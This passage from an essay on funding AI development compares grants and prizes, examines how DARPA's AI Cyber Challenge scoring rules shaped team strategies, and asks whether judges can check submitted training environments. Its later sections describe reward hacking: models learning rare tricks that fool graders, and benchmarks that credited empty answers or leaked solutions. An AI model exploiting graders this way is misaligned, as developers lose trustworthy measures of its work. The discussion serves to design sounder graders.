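Mathematics and coding came first in this market because they were easy to grade. A mathematics problem can have a single correct answer, and a software project often comes with tests. Coding also has a huge market, and developers have already seen models improve from training on it. Mathematics may now be becoming less important. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that learning from them transfers less well to other abilities.

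Interviewees expected the fastest growth to be in office work, such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. One founder said AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Office work is both, because businesses will pay for a model that files their expenses, and a program can check whether the right number is in the right box.

This should make a philanthropic funder cautious about paying for ordinary coding environments. Automatic patching matters for safety, but it is close to what AI companies already buy. If a foundation spends $1 million on general bug-fixing tasks, it may just save those companies $1 million. It could do more good by funding neglected parts of the problem, such as patching old software that hospitals still run but few paying customers care about.

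The gap is probably larger for skills that mainly benefit outsiders. For example, regulators and the public would gain a lot from a model that could reliably find mistakes in the safety tests that AI companies publish, but the companies might not be eager to pay for it. This skill would also be hard to grade, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real safety test.

The market neglects such skills partly because they are hard to grade, which also makes them hard to reward with a prize. If funders don't know how to recognise good work, they can't run a fair contest or write a precise specification for a purchase. They first need research into how to measure the skill, which a grant can pay for. If the research works, they can use the resulting grader to buy environments or run a contest. I think this is the best argument for push funding in AI safety, and it doesn't depend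 on prizes being wasteful.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, created a fund called the Alignment Project, which makes grants of this kind. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and puts the whole fund at more than £27 million. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing resources and expert support. Their subjects include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science.

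The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, which is not far from the $29.5 million DARPA listed for AIxCC. AIxCC's prizes up to and including the final went to ten organisations (the seven finalists and three small businesses that didn't reach the final). The Alignment Project could spread its money more widely, across 27 projects at £1 million each or 540 at £50,000.

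Many of these projects would be hard to turn into a contest. A researcher who uses complexity theory to study whether a weak system can supervise a stronger one may prove a useful theorem, or may show that the approach can't work. The second result is also useful, but a prize for a working method would pay nothing for it. A grant would fund the work in either case and give the researcher an income while doing it.

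Grants are faster than prizes when a funder already has good applications waiting. OpenAI's money allowed the institute to fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed, without a new selection process. Someone starting a new prize has to write rules, build tests and then wait for contestants to do the work.

The institute pays whether or not a project succeeds, and it relies on reviewers to recognise promising work in advance. OpenAI is a donor to the fund, and its announcement gives no research results. The Alignment Project therefore shows how a funder can organise grants, but not yet whether grants work better than prizes.

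### Paying some of the money early

A defender of prizes can reply that a sponsor can combine grants with a prize. In the earlier example, seven teams each needed $500,000, and a startup borrowing at 20 percent couldn't afford to compete for $4 million. Suppose the sponsor instead gives each of the seven teams $400,000 at the start, which uses $2.8 million, and offers the remaining $1.2 million as the prize. Each team now has to find only $100,000, and its winnings average about $171,000. That is more than the $144,000 the startup will owe on its loan, so it can enter. The sponsor spends the same $4 million, but it has to choose the seven teams before it sees their systems.

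AIxCC divided its money in almost the same proportions. The seven small-business awards came to $7 million, the seven semifinal prizes to $14 million, and the three final prizes to $8.5 million. DARPA committed $21 million, or 71 percent of the $29.5 million total, before the final, and the rest depended on how the systems performed in it.

The $21 million wasn't all push funding, because teams had to do well in the semifinal to get a share of the $14 million. That money then worked much like a grant for the next stage. Trail of Bits (2025) describes each finalist's $2 million as money for refining its system over the following year. Trail of Bits had also won a $1 million small-business award, so it received $3 million before the final and another $3 million for coming second.

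The semifinal let DARPA choose which teams to support based on working systems. It moved the problem of self-financing to an earlier and cheaper stage but did not remove it. Teams without a small-business award still had to pay their own way to the semifinal, and most of the 42 entrants won nothing there.

Early payment can also weaken the incentive to work. A finalist that had already received $2 million might have put in less effort, but the final prizes gave it a reason to keep working. They averaged about $1.2 million per team across the seven finalists, and first place paid $4 million more than fourth. The finalists also had their reputations to think about.

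AIxCC paid teams both before and after the final, so its results don't show how well either kind of payment would have worked alone. A foundation that offered only the $8.5 million in final prizes might have attracted far fewer teams. One that gave the seven finalists $3 million each and held no final might have received less reliable systems or received them late.

DARPA and ARPA-H offered $1.4 million, or $200,000 a team, for work after the final. This was a small version of the follow-on work that Che and colleagues recommend, at less than 5 percent of the combined total. A hospital network or government agency that expected to use the winning system could offer much more by promising the winner an advantage in bidding for several years of maintenance work.

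## How scoring rules shaped what teams built

Prize money affects who enters a contest, but what they build depends partly on the scoring rules. DARPA had already seen this in the Cyber Grand Challenge, its 2014–2016 contest for cyber reasoning systems.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge competed directly, patching the programs they were defending and producing exploits (inputs that take advantage of a flaw) to use against each other. The setting was artificial. Ordinary operating systems have hundreds of system calls, the requests a program makes for services such as reading a file, but Team Atlanta notes that the competition's software ran on an architecture with only seven.

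Part of the score was for availability, which meant keeping the defended programs running. A patch could lower that part of the score by slowing a program down or breaking it. Team Atlanta, many of whose members had taken part, recalls that systems tended to score higher if they put availability ahead of fixing bugs. Exploits had proved much harder to produce than patches, so it was often safe to leave a flaw unpatched.

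If a patch lost a team 10 points for reduced availability and a successful attack lost it 50, patching would be worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack were above 20 percent. When few rivals can write a working exploit, the best response to a known flaw would be to leave it unpatched. That is a poor strategy for a system that will later protect a hospital, where attackers have much more time. Team Atlanta's account is a contestant's recollection, but it describes a clear case of overfitting to the contest.

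Teams in AIxCC did not attack each other, so a system gained nothing by leaving a flaw in place. The organisers had also studied how the earlier contest was scored. DARPA's *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024), the rules for the semifinal, says that teams should work on finding and repairing flaws, not on analysing or defeating the scoring formula.

### What the semifinal rewarded

The semifinal formula added up points for discoveries and patches, then multiplied the total by a diversity factor and an accuracy factor. With seven kinds of flaw in play, finding and patching only one kind multiplied a system's score by 1.33, while finding and patching all seven doubled it. Each further discovery added less than the one before, but every patch added the same amount, so patches became relatively more valuable as a system's total grew.

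The accuracy factor fell as wrong submissions accumulated over the whole semifinal, and duplicates counted as wrong. Teams couldn't use AI models they had trained or tuned themselves. Every system ran on three machines of the same type, without internet access.

A system could score for a patch only if it had first found the flaw itself. Zhang and colleagues explain that this rule put some systems at a disadvantage because they were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. The rule was already in the draft in January 2024, when Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) described points for a patch that accompanied a proof of the flaw and stopped the crash.

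For the final, DARPA let teams submit patches without proofs. It also tested each patch against the organisers' own inputs and every crashing input that any team had submitted for the same flaw. Suppose a program crashes whenever a name is longer than 100 characters, and one system discovers this with a name of 500. A patch that rejected only names of exactly 500 characters would score nothing if another team had submitted a name of 600. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) says the changes encouraged patches that fix the root cause of a flaw instead of filtering out a particular input.

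DARPA also dropped the diversity multiplier and allowed custom models under strict conditions. It let teams design their own cloud setups, which gave engineers more freedom but also made mistakes more likely.

Results improved a lot between the semifinal and the final. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney), the programme manager reported that semifinal systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, averaging two hours per patch. In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch. The improvement can't all be credited to the new rules, because the software, the budgets and the available AI models had also changed.

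### How the final counted points

DARPA cut off each team's access to its own system when the 143-hour final began, so nobody could restart a program or fix a bug. Anything a system submitted after using up its $85,000 of cloud computing or its $50,000 of model credits didn't count. The final had 48 scored challenges, and for each one a system had 12 hours to examine a whole code base or six hours to examine a recent change.

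DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the value of each type of submission:

| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that reliably makes the program crash | 2 | 1 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a warning from another tool | 1 | 0.5 |
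| Bundle linking a proof to its patch | 4 | 2 |
| Bundle linking a proof, a patch and a warning | 7 | 5 |

A submission's value fell linearly with time: it earned its full value multiplied by 0.5 + (time left ÷ twice the total time), so a patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points. For warnings, the clock started when DARPA sent the warning out.

A bundle earned half the combined value of the proof and the patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a warning. A wrong bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but DARPA's formula removes the bonus for the warning when any link is wrong, so the largest loss seems to be 4.

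Bundles made proofs worth much more than their own 2 points. When there was no warning to link to, a system that immediately found, proved and patched a flaw could earn 12 points, compared with only 6 for patching it without a proof.

#### The accuracy multiplier

DARPA then multiplied a team's points from each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Zhang and colleagues give the same formula in their scoring appendix. At 90 percent accuracy the multiplier is 0.9999, so the team loses almost no points. The multiplier falls to 0.9375 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.59 at 20 percent.

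A proof counted as inaccurate if the crash couldn't be reproduced, as did a patch that didn't apply, didn't build or didn't fix any known flaw. DARPA also selected a small set of each team's patches that together fixed every flaw the team had fixed, and counted the rest as inaccurate. Wrong verdicts and wrong bundles also reduced accuracy.

Duplicate proofs didn't reduce accuracy, since a variety of crashing inputs is useful for testing patches. A patch that built correctly but failed the program's functional tests scored no points, but it didn't reduce accuracy either. DARPA reasoned that developers often revise a patch after automated tests reject it.

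#### What the formula couldn't cover

DARPA admitted that it couldn't rule out loopholes, so it also published a list of prohibited tactics. Teams weren't allowed to fix a program that released the same piece of memory twice by deleting every instruction that releases memory. They also weren't allowed to include a lookup table of likely projects and their flaws, or to have their systems compare a challenge with the original public code, which would have revealed what the organisers had changed.

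DARPA kept the names of the projects secret until the final began, which made it a held-out test. But the original code was public, so secrecy alone couldn't prevent teams from comparing the competition's code with it. To prevent this, the organisers relied on restricted internet access, audits and the threat of disqualification.

### When a doubtful patch pays

A hypothetical team submits one proof, one patch and one bundle at the very start of a challenge. All three are correct, so it has 12 points and perfect accuracy. Halfway through, its system produces a patch for another suspected flaw, but no proof.

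If the patch works, it adds 4.5 points. If it doesn't, three of the team's four submissions are accurate, so the multiplier falls to 1 − 0.25^4, or about 0.996, and the team loses 0.05 points. The team should therefore submit the patch if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of working.

The penalty rises as failures accumulate:

| Failed patches | Share accurate | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
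| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 11.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.938 | 11.25 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.802 | 9.63 |
| 12 | 20% | 0.590 | 7.08 |

After five failures, a sixth would lower the team's score by about 0.54 points. A success would add about 4.8, partly because it would also improve the team's accuracy. Another attempt would now raise the team's expected score if its chance of success were above about 10 percent, which is still a low threshold.

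A patch with a proof carries a slightly different risk, because the team will want to bundle them. Suppose a team has only a proof, worth 2 points, and immediately submits a patch and a bundle. If the patch is good, the team's score rises to 12. If it is bad, the team loses 1 point for the bundle, two of its three submissions are inaccurate, and its score falls to about 0.8. Submitting the patch and bundle therefore raises the team's expected score if the patch has at least an 11 percent chance of working.

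These calculations suggest that the formula penalized guesses less than it may have appeared to. A maintainer who received ten patches, only two of which worked, would probably stop reading them. A team that submitted those patches would lose about 41 percent of its points on that challenge, but might still outscore a team that submitted nothing.

The examples treat each patch as a separate risk, though. A single fault in a program can produce dozens of bad patches, which quickly increases the penalty. A team that couldn't intervene for six days had good reason to worry about this.

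### How teams responded

#### Proofs

All seven systems submitted new proofs as soon as possible, because speed earned more points and duplicates didn't harm accuracy. But when a system submitted several proofs of one flaw, DARPA scored only the last, so a needless duplicate halfway through reduced the proof's value from 2 points to 1.5. Every team therefore built a way to recognise duplicates, for instance by comparing where the program had crashed.

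Some of these filters discarded too much. One challenge, based on the networking program shadowsocks, had five flaws planted on different lines of a single function. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one flaw. A team might lose half a point if its filter let through a duplicate, but could miss out on 12 if the filter discarded a new flaw.

Extra proofs could also defeat other teams' patches, and Trail of Bits explained in *AIxCC finals*, published just before the results, that its system submitted some proofs for that reason. DARPA had again given teams a reason to attack each other's work, but this time the attacks exposed weak patches. A patch also had to survive them to earn points, so no team could win by leaving flaws alone.

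#### Patches without proofs

Three systems could submit patches without proofs, and all three delayed doing so. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and also checked how well its proved patches were doing. The system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, a Texas A&M University team, waited until half the time had passed. Lacrosse, a team from a Minneapolis company, waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

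Delaying a patch's submission gives the system a chance to find a proof, which would allow it to test the patch and earn points for a bundle. On a six-hour challenge, Theori's minimum wait reduced the value of a patch from 6 points to about 5.6. Lacrosse's wait reduced it to about 3.25, nearly the lowest possible value.

Trail of Bits and Shellphish, a team based at Arizona State University, never submitted patches without proofs. Trail of Bits attributed the decision to the accuracy penalty. Team Atlanta's system could produce such patches, but the team disabled the feature after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. By the calculation above, a few careful guesses on each challenge would probably have raised a team's score unless almost all of them were wrong. Team Atlanta may have known from its benchmark that almost all would be wrong, or it may have worried that it couldn't stop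 its system from submitting many bad patches.

Trail of Bits thought Theori had used a mathematical model to decide how much risk to take, allowing up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by a proof. This was Trail of Bits' best guess from interviews, before it had seen the other teams' code.

#### Fewer, narrower patches

If three crashes come from one mistake, a system that patches each crash separately may submit three patches that fix the same mistake. DARPA would count one as accurate and two as inaccurate. Four systems avoided this by calculating the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they had found.

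The teams balanced speed and accuracy differently. The systems from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits recalculated the set whenever a new proof arrived and submitted the result immediately. 42-b3yond-6ug, a team based at Northwestern University, recalculated every hour. Shellphish's system waited at least an hour before submitting, which on a six-hour challenge lowered its score by half a point per patch and a further quarter point per bundle. In the 12-point example, one redundant patch lowers the score by only 0.05. The delay may have helped Shellphish remove bad patches as well as duplicates, because its system also spent five minutes trying to break each patched program. All its counted patches were accurate, but it finished fifth.

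The team 42-b3yond-6ug designed its system to produce "super patches" that each fixed several flaws at once. Trail of Bits admired them as a way to avoid accuracy penalties, but DARPA awarded up to 6 points for each selected patch, however many flaws it fixed. A patch that fixed two flaws could therefore earn at most 6 points, when two separate patches could have earned 12.

In the shadowsocks challenge, five flaws repeated the same mistake, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five with a single patch. A maintainer might well prefer this to five separate changes, but under DARPA's formula the single patch could earn at most 6 points, compared with 30 for five patches. DARPA preferred specific patches to discourage sweeping changes that hide problems, but its rule also gave less credit to a sensible general repair.

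The lack of a penalty for patches that failed functional tests may also have influenced 42-b3yond-6ug, the only team whose system didn't run a project's own tests before submitting a patch.

#### Warnings left unanswered

DARPA sent out 13 warnings about possible flaws, eight correct and five false, and wanted systems to recognise both kinds. But three teams relied mainly on proofs. Their systems called a warning correct when it matched a crash they had produced, but never called one false, because failing to find a crash doesn't prove that there isn't one.

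Trail of Bits' system answered only one warning. Team Atlanta's answered eight and accepted two false ones. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug used a language model to judge warnings instead. Shellphish got nine of the 13 warnings right and 42-b3yond-6ug got ten, which earned 42-b3yond-6ug more points from warnings than any other team.

A team that already had several accurate submissions on the challenge would have gained even by guessing at random whether a warning was real. An immediate guess would earn half a point on average, and a wrong one would usually lose much less than that. But correct verdicts on all 13 warnings would have directly earned only 13 points, about the same as one flaw that a system found, proved and patched quickly, so teams had little reason to spend months improving this part of their systems. If DARPA had cared mainly about triage, which means separating real warnings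 from false ones, it would have needed to offer more points for it.

#### Commercial models and unused money

Few teams invested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two teams fine-tuned such models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. It trained a version of Meta's Llama to help its system find the code relevant to a repair.

The rules made commercial models more convenient than custom ones. Teams received free credits for commercial models, while a custom model had to run on the team's cloud account and use up its computing budget. To use one, the team also had to get approval at least a week before the round, publish the finished model and give the organisers everything needed to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues add that fine-tuning was expensive and uncertain, and that suitable training data was hard to get. Writing better prompts for a leading commercial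 model was a safer use of an engineer's time.

DARPA required teams to publish their custom models so that others could benefit, but this also discouraged teams from making them. More work on open-weight models would have helped, for example, a hospital that wants to keep its code on its own computers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a separate track for open-weight models.

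According to Carney, teams spent $82,000 of the $350,000 in credits available for language models in the final. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their allowance. Money wasn't the main limit on how much their systems used AI.

### The scoreboard

DARPA's scoreboard lists the points each team earned before the accuracy penalty. The penalties in this table are the difference between those points and the final score:

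| Team | Proofs | Patches | Warnings | Bundles | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
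| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta earned more than three quarters of its points from patches and bundles, as DARPA had intended when it made repair worth more than discovery. 42-b3yond-6ug earned almost as many points as Team Atlanta for proofs but came sixth because it earned so few for patches.

Penalties for inaccuracy decided second place. Before penalties, Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

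Only 44 percent of Theori's submissions were accurate. Team Atlanta put this figure into the formula and got a multiplier of 0.904, which would mean a loss of nearly 10 percent. Theori actually lost about 7 percent, because DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately. A burst of bad patches on one challenge didn't affect the points from the others.

The evidence is mixed on whether submitting unproven patches hurt Theori's score. Zhang and colleagues found that its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and they suspect that its system was generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. More than a third of its counted proofs were also inaccurate. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches that had no proofs. If all three scored, they were worth between 9 and 18 points before penalties, so the unproven patches may have gained at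 least as many points as they lost.

The multiplier had only a modest effect on the ranking. Even without any penalties, Theori would have been more than 160 points behind Team Atlanta.

### Why reliability decided the result

The organisers released challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but the records show no activity from Trail of Bits' system after the third phase or from Theori's after the fourth. Both teams still won prizes. Zhang and colleagues found that Team Atlanta built most of its lead in the later phases, when its closest rivals' systems had stopped working.

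Other systems had narrower failures. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of computing resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug scored low on patches because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted them. If the team had earned as many patch points per proof as Trail of Bits did, it would have gained about 120 points, enough for second place even without any extra bundles.

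The Java challenges are a fairer comparison of ability, because nearly all the planted Java flaws came in the first two phases, while most systems were still running. After penalties, Team Atlanta scored 122.1 on Java and Theori scored 106.3. On challenges in C, the other language in the contest, Team Atlanta scored 270.6 and Theori 104.4. Even the Java comparison is imperfect, because Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on poi, a Java project with seven of the 23 planted Java flaws.

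Reliability mattered even though the scoring formula didn't include it, because DARPA added up points over 143 hours and didn't allow repairs. A system that earned 3 points an hour throughout would finish with 429, while one that earned 4.5 points an hour but stopped after 60 hours would finish with 270. A single standard tool could also find about half the planted flaws, so staying online was often worth more than a more sophisticated method.

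#### How Team Atlanta prepared for failure

Team Atlanta built three systems for finding flaws that shared as little as possible, so if one broke down, the others could carry on. One took a cautious approach that would work with most programs. Another made extensive changes to how a C program was built, which could reveal more but was more likely to fail.

Similarly, when one AI agent in its patching system failed to repair a flaw, another took over. *PatchIsland* explains that agents working at the same time used models from different companies, so that one company's usage limits wouldn't stop all of them. The system repaired 31 of the 43 flaws it attempted in the final.

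This redundancy was expensive. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 of its computing and model budgets, while Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and Theori $31,800. The other two teams spent less partly because their systems weren't running for the whole contest. Trail of Bits pointed out that it had spent $181 per point, compared with Team Atlanta's $263. But the rules gave no points for saving money, so Team Atlanta was right to spend it.

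Even Team Atlanta nearly failed in the final. DARPA rejected patches that changed the harness, the small program that feeds test inputs into the software. Team Atlanta's system therefore skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, on the assumption that it belonged to a harness. (Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to make it crash.) Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of test projects. If they did the same in the final, the system would skip every file and patch nothing.

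In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast about the contest, team leader Taesoo Kim recalled that his team found the problem six hours before the deadline and had to wake people at 5 a.m. to fix it. As far as the team knew, that one line of code could have cost it $4 million. The bug wouldn't have mattered in the end, because the final's projects didn't have the prefix.

#### How far to trust this explanation

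Many of the people who wrote the main study of AIxCC also built the winning system. Kim is one of its authors, and 11 of the 23 work at Georgia Tech, where Team Atlanta is based. Another six come from Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest. These authors might prefer an explanation that credits the winner's engineering and the organisers' design.

Still, their account includes results unfavorable to Team Atlanta. It reports the failure on poi and rates Theori's system as the best at finding flaws in Java. The authors also discussed the results with all seven finalists. The data are the weak point because teams chose which logs to upload, and the records show more clearly that a system went quiet than why it did.

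The programme manager, Andrew Carney, said in the podcast that the scoreboard accurately reflected the teams' performance in the competition but not their "potential or even capability today".

If one of these systems stopped, a company using it would notice and restart it, perhaps within an hour. DARPA's ban on human help measured whether a system could run alone for six days. That is useful to know, but it is a stricter test than most users need. The ban also meant that after a crash in the third phase, the organisers couldn't see what the system might have done in the next four. A future contest could let each team restart its system once for a fixed points penalty. Reliability would still count, but the organisers would learn more about how well each system finds and repairs flaws.

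## Whether organisers can check a submitted environment

In AIxCC, the organisers wrote the scoring rules and contestants built systems to score well under them. A contest for training environments partly reverses these roles, because contestants write the grader and the judges must check whether it works.

Judges can read a grader's code and test it on a few right and wrong answers, but this may not reveal much. A grader can seem sound until a capable model trains against it, because training involves far more attempts than a judge can watch, and it reinforces whatever scores well.

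Suppose an environment has 500 tasks, and a model finds a trick that fools the grader about once in every 10,000 attempts. Judges who watch 200 attempts have a 2 percent chance of seeing it. A training run that tries each task 64 times makes 32,000 attempts and has a 96 percent chance of including it. The trick scores 1 on tasks where honest attempts usually score 0, so training makes the model more likely to repeat it. After more training, it may become the model's usual approach.

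### What makes a good environment

One researcher told Barber and Denain that soundness matters most, meaning that a model must really have solved the task to get a high reward. A grader can fail to ensure this in two ways.

A submitted environment can give passing scores to bad work. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from freelance programming jobs, didn't fully block access to the answers, so an agent could score 100 percent without doing the jobs. Sierra and OpenAI, which built these benchmarks, had much more experience than most contest entrants.

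A grader can also reject good work. When it invited people to submit tasks, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, listed the faults it worried about. The scoring program might require an exact format not given in the instructions, a necessary file might be missing, or a website might block the cloud computer the model was using.

Passing bad work teaches a model to cheat, while rejecting good work mostly wastes computing time. Rejecting good work also makes a task look harder than it is, which is a problem if the sponsor pays extra for hard tasks.

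#### Tasks a model sometimes solves

A good training task is also one that the model solves only some of the time. Methods like GRPO compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes.

A task with a very low or very high pass rate has nearly the same problem. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ:

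| Pass rate | Chance of a useful comparison, 8 attempts | Chance of a useful comparison, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, all eight attempts in a batch of eight fail 85 percent of the time, which leaves the model nothing to learn from, so a developer needs much larger batches to train on such tasks.

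A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be impossible. One founder said that such a task is acceptable only if another person has completed it without seeing the solution.

A moderate pass rate can be misleading too. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions passes 25 percent of the time, which looks like an ideal difficulty. Training would then strengthen whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. METR told contributors to avoid tasks that an agent could pass by blindly answering yes or no.

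#### A spread of difficulty

The pass rate also depends on the model. A task that one model solves 5 percent of the time may be impossible for a smaller model and trivial for next year's. Developers therefore want tasks with a range of difficulty. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since some of the tasks at 0 percent become solvable as the model improves on the others. Contest judges who test entries with only one model could reject an environment that would suit another.

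Benchmarks, by contrast, can include tasks that every current model fails, because those tasks leave room to measure better models later. METR wanted tasks for measurement, so it asked for work that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20. It preferred a reliable scoring guide for human graders to an unreliable automatic grader. Human grading is reasonable for a few dozen attempts but not for 32,000, so a task that needs it can be good enough for a benchmark but unsuitable for training.

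### How bounties set the price

The published bounties pay for different things, which affects what people build. Under its February 2024 rules, METR paid three times what it would cost to hire a person to do the task. If an engineer charging $100 an hour would need ten hours, the base price was $3,000. METR might add 50 percent if the task tested an important ability that its collection lacked, was easy to set up, and was unlikely to be in a model's training data.

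The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead paid for the time needed to build an evaluation. Its bounty for tests of dangerous autonomous abilities, which opened in late 2024, offered £100 to £200 per development hour. AISI expected a successful task to earn £3,000 to £15,000.

METR's formula is best for builders who can quickly create a task that takes a long time to solve. This suited METR, which was short of long tasks, but it also gave builders a reason to exaggerate how long a task would take. METR limited this by setting the price itself when it approved the written plan. It also required someone other than the author to do a test run and log progress about every half hour. AISI's formula gives builders less reason to inflate the task's length and more reason to inflate their own hours. AISI also based payment on how well the result met its criteria, so extra hours alone weren't supposed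 to earn builders more.

METR and AISI both reviewed a design before the contributor built it. METR paid $200 for a detailed specification that it liked. AISI asked for designs by 14 December 2024, gave the people it selected £2,000 each for computing, and offered them feedback until the final deadline of 15 March 2025. A builder risked much less than an AIxCC entrant, who had to produce a complete system before the semifinal. But the sponsor had to choose people before seeing their finished work, as it would with a grant.

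#### Fixed prices and a shortage of reviewers

Prime Intellect publishes a list of jobs with fixed prices. According to its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), anyone could attempt the smaller ones, which paid $100 to $500. Jobs worth $1,000 to more than $5,000 went to builders whose applications the company had approved.

A contributor earns the bounty when Prime Intellect merges the code into its collection. The company requires an environment to run without extra configuration and asks for sample output. Contributors may use AI to write code, but they have to understand the original source and explain anything that looks odd, and saying that the AI did it is not an acceptable explanation.

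For the larger bounties, a new version of an established benchmark must also reproduce the known scores of several models. This test is useful and takes little effort. If a model scored 62 percent on the original and 40 percent on the new version, the builder has probably made a mistake. But a faithful copy includes the original's faults. To reproduce τ-bench's scores exactly, the builder would have had to count empty responses as successes, as the original did. The test also doesn't work for an entirely new environment, which has no earlier scores to match.

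Fixed prices encourage people to finish listed jobs quickly, so quality depends heavily on the reviewers. In two months, Prime Intellect gathered more than 400 environments through its bounties and a residency programme. By late October 2025 it counted a little over 80 reviewed implementations, or about one in five. Many of the others may be fine, but anyone who wants to train on them would have to check them first. The company planned to expand to thousands of environments and asked partner organisations to volunteer reviewers' time and help formalise its criteria.

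### What panels of judges reward

SafeBench was a contest for benchmarks that measure AI safety, run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, with support from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Four expert judges, including the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, were to assess the entries. The contest offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and accepted entries from March 2024 to February 2025.

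SafeBench contestants could submit a research paper about their benchmark if they had published it after the contest opened. This saved them work, but SafeBench could end up rewarding papers that researchers would have written anyway. By default, contestants had to publish their code and data, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. METR instead asked contributors to keep tasks off the public web so that models wouldn't train on them. A sponsor who wants both outside scrutiny and a held-out test could publish some of the tasks and keep the rest secret.

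SafeBench also required entries to distinguish safety from general ability. Suppose a benchmark for honesty asks difficult history questions and counts every false answer as a lie. A model that learns more history will get a better honesty score without becoming more honest. Checking this requirement takes expert judgement as well as software tests, because a grader with no bugs could still measure the wrong thing.

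#### The OpenEnv Challenge

The OpenEnv Challenge of 2026 was a contest for training environments built with OpenEnv, an open-source toolkit. Meta's PyTorch team, Hugging Face and the software company Unsloth sponsored it. The prize pool was $10,000 in credits for Hugging Face's services, plus the chance to write for the PyTorch blog.

An entrant with the username hjerpe noted in *OpenEnv Challenge* that the judges would evaluate entries mainly on a blog post, which the official rules confirm. *Linux/PyTorch Foundation Workshop w. Meta, HuggingFace, and Unsloth*, published by Berkeley RDI, the University of California centre that hosted the contest, lists five criteria: creative and robust use of OpenEnv, technical excellence, storytelling, an open-source demonstration, and a wrapper that would let the environment work with the centre's other benchmarks.

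Entrants did have to publish the environment and the code for a training run, so the judges could have tested both. But the rules didn't commit the judges to doing so. Entrants also had an obvious reason under the rules to spend time on their blog posts, because a team with a sound grader could lose to one with a weaker grader and a more engaging post.

Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) announced on 13 May that GPU Scheduler had come first, MateFin second and SylloGym third. It called the contestants' environments production-ready but gave no pass rates or training results for the winners.

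A blog post can still contain good evidence. In hjerpe's environment, a model answers questions by looking at a database's structure and running searches. The entrant trained a small model on it and planned to report that the model's success rate had risen from 0 to about 30 percent, along with an analysis of its failures. This suggests that the environment can teach a model something. But the model had only about 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, so it was less likely to find subtle ways to cheat. Entrants also chose which results to report.

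#### A stricter set of rules

Meta and its partners held other OpenEnv contests, including one in India announced on PyTorch's *OpenEnv AI Hackathon* (2026) page. The rules for one OpenEnv hackathon required much more testing. Each entry needed at least three tasks, from easy to hard, with automatic graders that gave scores between 0 and 1.

The organisers first checked that each environment ran and that its author's baseline results were reproducible. They planned to then run a standard open-weight model on every environment that passed, to see how much the scores varied. Finally, engineers from Meta and Hugging Face would review the best entries, partly to look for exploits. An environment was disqualified if its grader always gave the same score.

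These rules would catch many broken entries, including those with tasks that the test model always or never solves. They are also fairly cheap to apply because software does the first two stages. But a standard model that attempts the tasks a few times is no more likely than the judges in the earlier example to find a one-in-10,000 trick. The organisers left finding such tricks to the engineers in the final stage.

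### Humanity's Last Exam

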